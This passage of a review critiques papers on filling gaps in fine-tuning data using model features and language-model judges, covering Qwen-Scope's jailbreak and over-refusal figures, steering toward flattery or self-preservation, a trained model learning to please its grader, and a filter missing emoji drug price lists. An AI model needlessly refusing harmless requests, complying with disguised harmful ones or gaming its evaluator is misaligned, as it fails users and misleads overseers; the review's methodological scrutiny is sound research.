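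The scores may also not be comparable. The researchers obtained 62.60 with LoRA, which trains small additional sets of weights throughout the model. When they trained only the final layer, the same method scored 49.12. They say they use this simpler setting for side experiments unless they specify otherwise, but they don't say which setting produced 45.57 and 50.61. If the random-feature score came from final-layer training, random features did slightly better than missing ones, and the comparison doesn't support targeting.

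A cleaner test kept the number of examples at 200 and varied how many of the missing features they covered. Scores rose steadily as coverage increased from 30 to 100 per cent, which supports spreading examples over more features. The gain was modest, with the score rising from 45.60 to 49.12 over that range in the main results for the simpler setting.

Some gaps remained after the first round of filling. In a separate experiment, the program searched again after training and found 113 missing features. Another round of generation and training raised the score from 61.08 to 64.18.

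Results on other tasks were mostly favourable. With 300 generated examples, accuracy at predicting which of two answers people prefer rose from 62.9 to 76.2 per cent, compared with 72.8 for the best competing method. With 2,000 examples, the model's answers to general instructions won 20.3 per cent of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo after an adjustment for length, compared with 11.3 for the best competing method. Experiments on steering a model towards or away from flattery and self-preservation also showed large gains, but the method retained only three examples for them, so those results may be weak evidence about coverage.

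The gains nearly disappeared on maths and programming. Across three models, accuracy on GSM8K rose by 0.3 to 1.5 points, and one of the models did not improve on programming. The researchers suggest that features from a single layer don't capture reasoning that takes several steps.

### Fewer needless refusals, more successful attacks

*Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) applies a similar method to safety training. A model trained to refuse harmful requests may still comply with unusual ones and may refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous.

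The Qwen Team began with prompts from WildJailbreak, a public collection of harmful and harmless requests, some direct and some disguised. A language model judged which features of Qwen3-8B were relevant to safety, and a program looked for relevant features that the prompts did not activate. GPT-4 then wrote a direct request for each of these target features, and disguised versions of each request. GPT-3.5 wrote most of the responses, refusing requests labelled harmful and answering the rest normally. The program kept only requests that activated the intended feature.

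The generated data covered 99.74 per cent of the target features. The method almost guarantees such a high figure, because the program uses the same features to choose targets, accept examples and calculate coverage. The data's effect on the trained model is more informative. Every model in the table also learned from 50,000 general instructions.

| Safety training data | Successful attacks (%) | Refusal rate (%) | Safety accuracy (%) |
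|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0 | 3.5 | 61.75 |
| 8,000 real examples | 22.0 | 34.5 | 71.75 |
| 4,000 real, 4,000 generated without targeting | 20.0 | 36.0 | 72.00 |
| 4,000 real, 4,000 generated for features | 24.0 | 20.5 | 77.75 |
| 120,000 real examples | 21.0 | 21.5 | 78.75 |

The refusal rate appears to count refusals of harmless requests, since each accuracy equals 100 minus the average of the other two columns. The higher accuracy with targeted data comes entirely from fewer refusals, because the rate of successful attacks was 4 points higher than with untargeted data.

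All the rates are multiples of half a percentage point, which suggests 200 test requests of each kind. If so, the difference of eight successful attacks could be chance, but the difference of 31 needless refusals probably isn't. Targeting therefore seems to have made the model more useful without clearly making it safer. Whether that is an improvement depends on how harmful each error is. If one successful attack does as much harm as four needless refusals, the targeted model is slightly worse than the untargeted one.

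The experiment is one of the best-controlled tests of an automatic method, because both versions used the same numbers of real and generated examples. But the Qwen Team doesn't report whether the model improved on requests that activate the newly covered features. The targeted data may have reduced refusals for another reason, such as containing more harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

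### Searching for gaps relative to a goal

The program in *Less is Enough* can find only features that at least one anchor example activates. *Diagnosing Capability Gaps in Fine-Tuning Data* (Asgari Taghanaki, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from a written goal. Its program, GoalCover, asks a practitioner questions about the goal, such as which medical specialties a system should cover, and splits it into subgoals. A version of GPT-4 then scores each training example from 0 to 1 for how well it supports each subgoal, and explains the score. For subgoals with a low average score, another step summarizes the explanations and recommends what to add.

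Asking practitioners questions can reveal a subject missing from every available dataset, as long as somebody thinks to mention it. The published experiments don't test this step, because the researchers wrote example subgoals themselves instead of having practitioners answer the questions.

To test whether GoalCover can detect gaps, the researchers created some. For example, they removed every bill that mentioned health or hospitals from a collection of legal texts, and the average score for healthcare terminology fell from 0.232 to 0.022. In all six tests, the targeted subgoal lost the largest share of its score. The researchers report an average loss of 25.6 per cent for targeted subgoals, but the six figures in their table average 31.9 per cent. The tests show that GPT-4 can detect when a topic is missing, but not that a model trained on the remaining data would fail on that topic.

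An average score is also a poor measure of coverage. Suppose 300 of 1,000 medical examples are about cardiology and score 1 for it, while the rest score 0. The average is 0.3. Adding 9,000 examples about other specialties lowers it to 0.03, although the number of cardiology examples hasn't changed. Similarly, when the researchers removed bills that mentioned money in the experiment, the score for healthcare terminology rose from 0.232 to 0.281, although nobody had added any text about healthcare. Counting the examples above a certain score would avoid the problem.

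In the training experiment, Qwen-3-14B learned to write financial summaries of government reports. GPT-5 scored its summaries from 1 to 5, and these scores also served as the training reward.

| Training data | Examples | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0 | 3.21 |
| Original reports | 9,216 | 3.77 |
| Reports that GoalCover judged relevant | 4,375 | 4.12 |
| Generated examples | 2,209 | 4.02 |
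| Original and generated | 11,425 | 3.92 |
| Relevant and generated | 6,584 | 4.20 |

Removing data accounted for most of the improvement over the original reports. Adding generated examples to the relevant reports to fill gaps raised the score by only 0.08, and even this gain is uncertain. Across ten kinds of report, adding generated examples raised the score for one, left three unchanged and lowered six. This breakdown also doesn't match the totals. Training on the relevant reports alone scored at least 4.2 for every kind but 4.12 overall, which is possible only if some reports belonged to none of the ten kinds and scored much lower. The experiment also lacks a comparison with 2,209 examples generated without reference to the gaps.

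### Decisions left to people

The four methods automate different decisions. The table shows who or what makes each one.

| Method | Goal | Which gaps matter | Correct answer | Acceptance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jayaraman and colleagues | Researchers choose maths | Researchers set a density threshold | Mistral Large | None described |
| *Less is Enough* | Researchers choose a task and an anchor set | GPT-4o mini, using written criteria | Follows from the feature or from Llama's text | Feature must be active |
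| *Qwen-Scope* | Researchers choose safety and the starting prompts | A language model scores relevance | Mostly GPT-3.5, following a label | Feature must be active |
| Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues | A practitioner, with a model's help | GPT-4 scores each subgoal | A language model | Another language-model check |

People still choose the goal in every case, and set the thresholds. The choice of threshold can matter a great deal, as the fall in feature coverage from 81.78 to 45.8 per cent shows. Language models make most of the other decisions, including what counts as the correct answer.

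Checking that a feature is active doesn't establish that the answer is correct. One generated request in *Less is Enough* asks how people cheat on tests and adds "help me write a story about it". The explanation describes it as a clear attempt at academic dishonesty, but another reader might see an ordinary request for fiction. In an example for predicting preferences, both answers show a correct way to join two pieces of text in JavaScript. The method marks one as better because it is more common, though a programmer could reasonably have no preference.

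*Qwen-Scope* also describes a way to choose relevant features without having a model judge their relevance. The Qwen Team used labelled texts to find features that were active more often in toxic texts than in clean ones. A few such features could classify new English texts with an F1 score above 0.90, and using a tenth of the labelled data preserved about 99 per cent of the performance. People could therefore identify the relevant features by labelling a few hundred texts. However, features found in English worked less well for distant languages, especially Amharic.

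None of these four papers compares gaps chosen by people with gaps chosen by a program on the same task. Lippmann and colleagues' comparison of people with GPT-3.5 comes close, but both started from an error the researchers had already found. In a direct comparison, experts and a program would each choose 200 gaps in the same dataset. The same generator would write one example for each gap, and researchers would test models trained on each set of examples on real inputs with human labels. Experts might prefer gaps that would cause serious harm, and the program might find gaps nobody had thought of.

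### When related models name the gap, write the example and judge it

Language models used for several steps may share the same blind spot. Suppose a program looks for gaps in the training data of the moderation filter, and one feature responds to rows of leaf and pill emoji that drug sellers use as price lists. If the labelling model describes the feature as "decorative emoji", the program discards it as irrelevant and generates no examples for it. This doesn't lower coverage, which counts only features judged relevant. A judge model from the same family may then approve a price list that the filter failed to block.

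Shared mistakes also make checking less effective. Suppose a generator gives 10 per cent of its examples the wrong answer. A reviewer who catches nine in ten of these mistakes reduces the error rate to about 1 per cent. If the reviewer is a similar model with the same misconceptions, it may catch hardly any, and the error rate will stay near 10 per cent. (These numbers are invented.)

GoalCover is the most exposed to this risk. Versions of GPT-4 select the reports that support the goal, and GPT-5, from the same company, scores the summaries both during training and in the final evaluation. The trained model may learn to write whatever GPT-5 scores highly, and if GPT-4 shares a preference with GPT-5, the filtered reports could look better than they are. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues acknowledge that GoalCover relies on a single evaluator to score training examples, and suggest comparing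 that evaluator with others. Financial analysts could also rate the summaries without knowing which data the model was trained on.

The toxicity result in *Less is Enough* is more trustworthy because its final test uses human labels, so the score should not have risen if GPT-4o mini had chosen useless features. The maths tests have a similar safeguard because their answers are known. In the instruction experiment, however, GPT-4 Turbo compared its own answers with the trained model's, though it also judged every rival method.

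*Less is Enough* provides some evidence on how much these models' mistakes matter. In its experiments, reversing 20 per cent of the relevance ratings lowered the toxicity score from 62.60 to 59.69, and swapping 20 per cent of the feature descriptions for unrelated ones lowered it to 58.85. These mistakes were random, but a shared blind spot would remove the same kinds of example every time. That could leave the average score almost unchanged while the model kept failing on emoji price lists.

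As another check, the Qwen Team used Gemini 3 Flash instead to write both the requests and the responses, and reports very similar results. This makes it less likely that the improvement depended on quirks of GPT-4 or GPT-3.5. The check doesn't test whether the judge chose the right features, because both generators worked from feature descriptions.

In *Less is Enough*, two people also checked a sample of the features that GPT-4o mini had classified as relevant. They agreed that 84 to 86 per cent were relevant, depending on the task, and that 4 to 6 per cent were not. But they didn't check the features it had rejected, which could include relevant ones. If GPT-4o mini rejected 60,000 features and was wrong about one in a thousand, it would have missed 60 relevant features. For comparison, the program found 214 missing features for toxicity. Detecting such a low error rate would require a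 large sample of the rejected features, so reviewers might do better to start with those that are most active in texts people have labelled as toxic.
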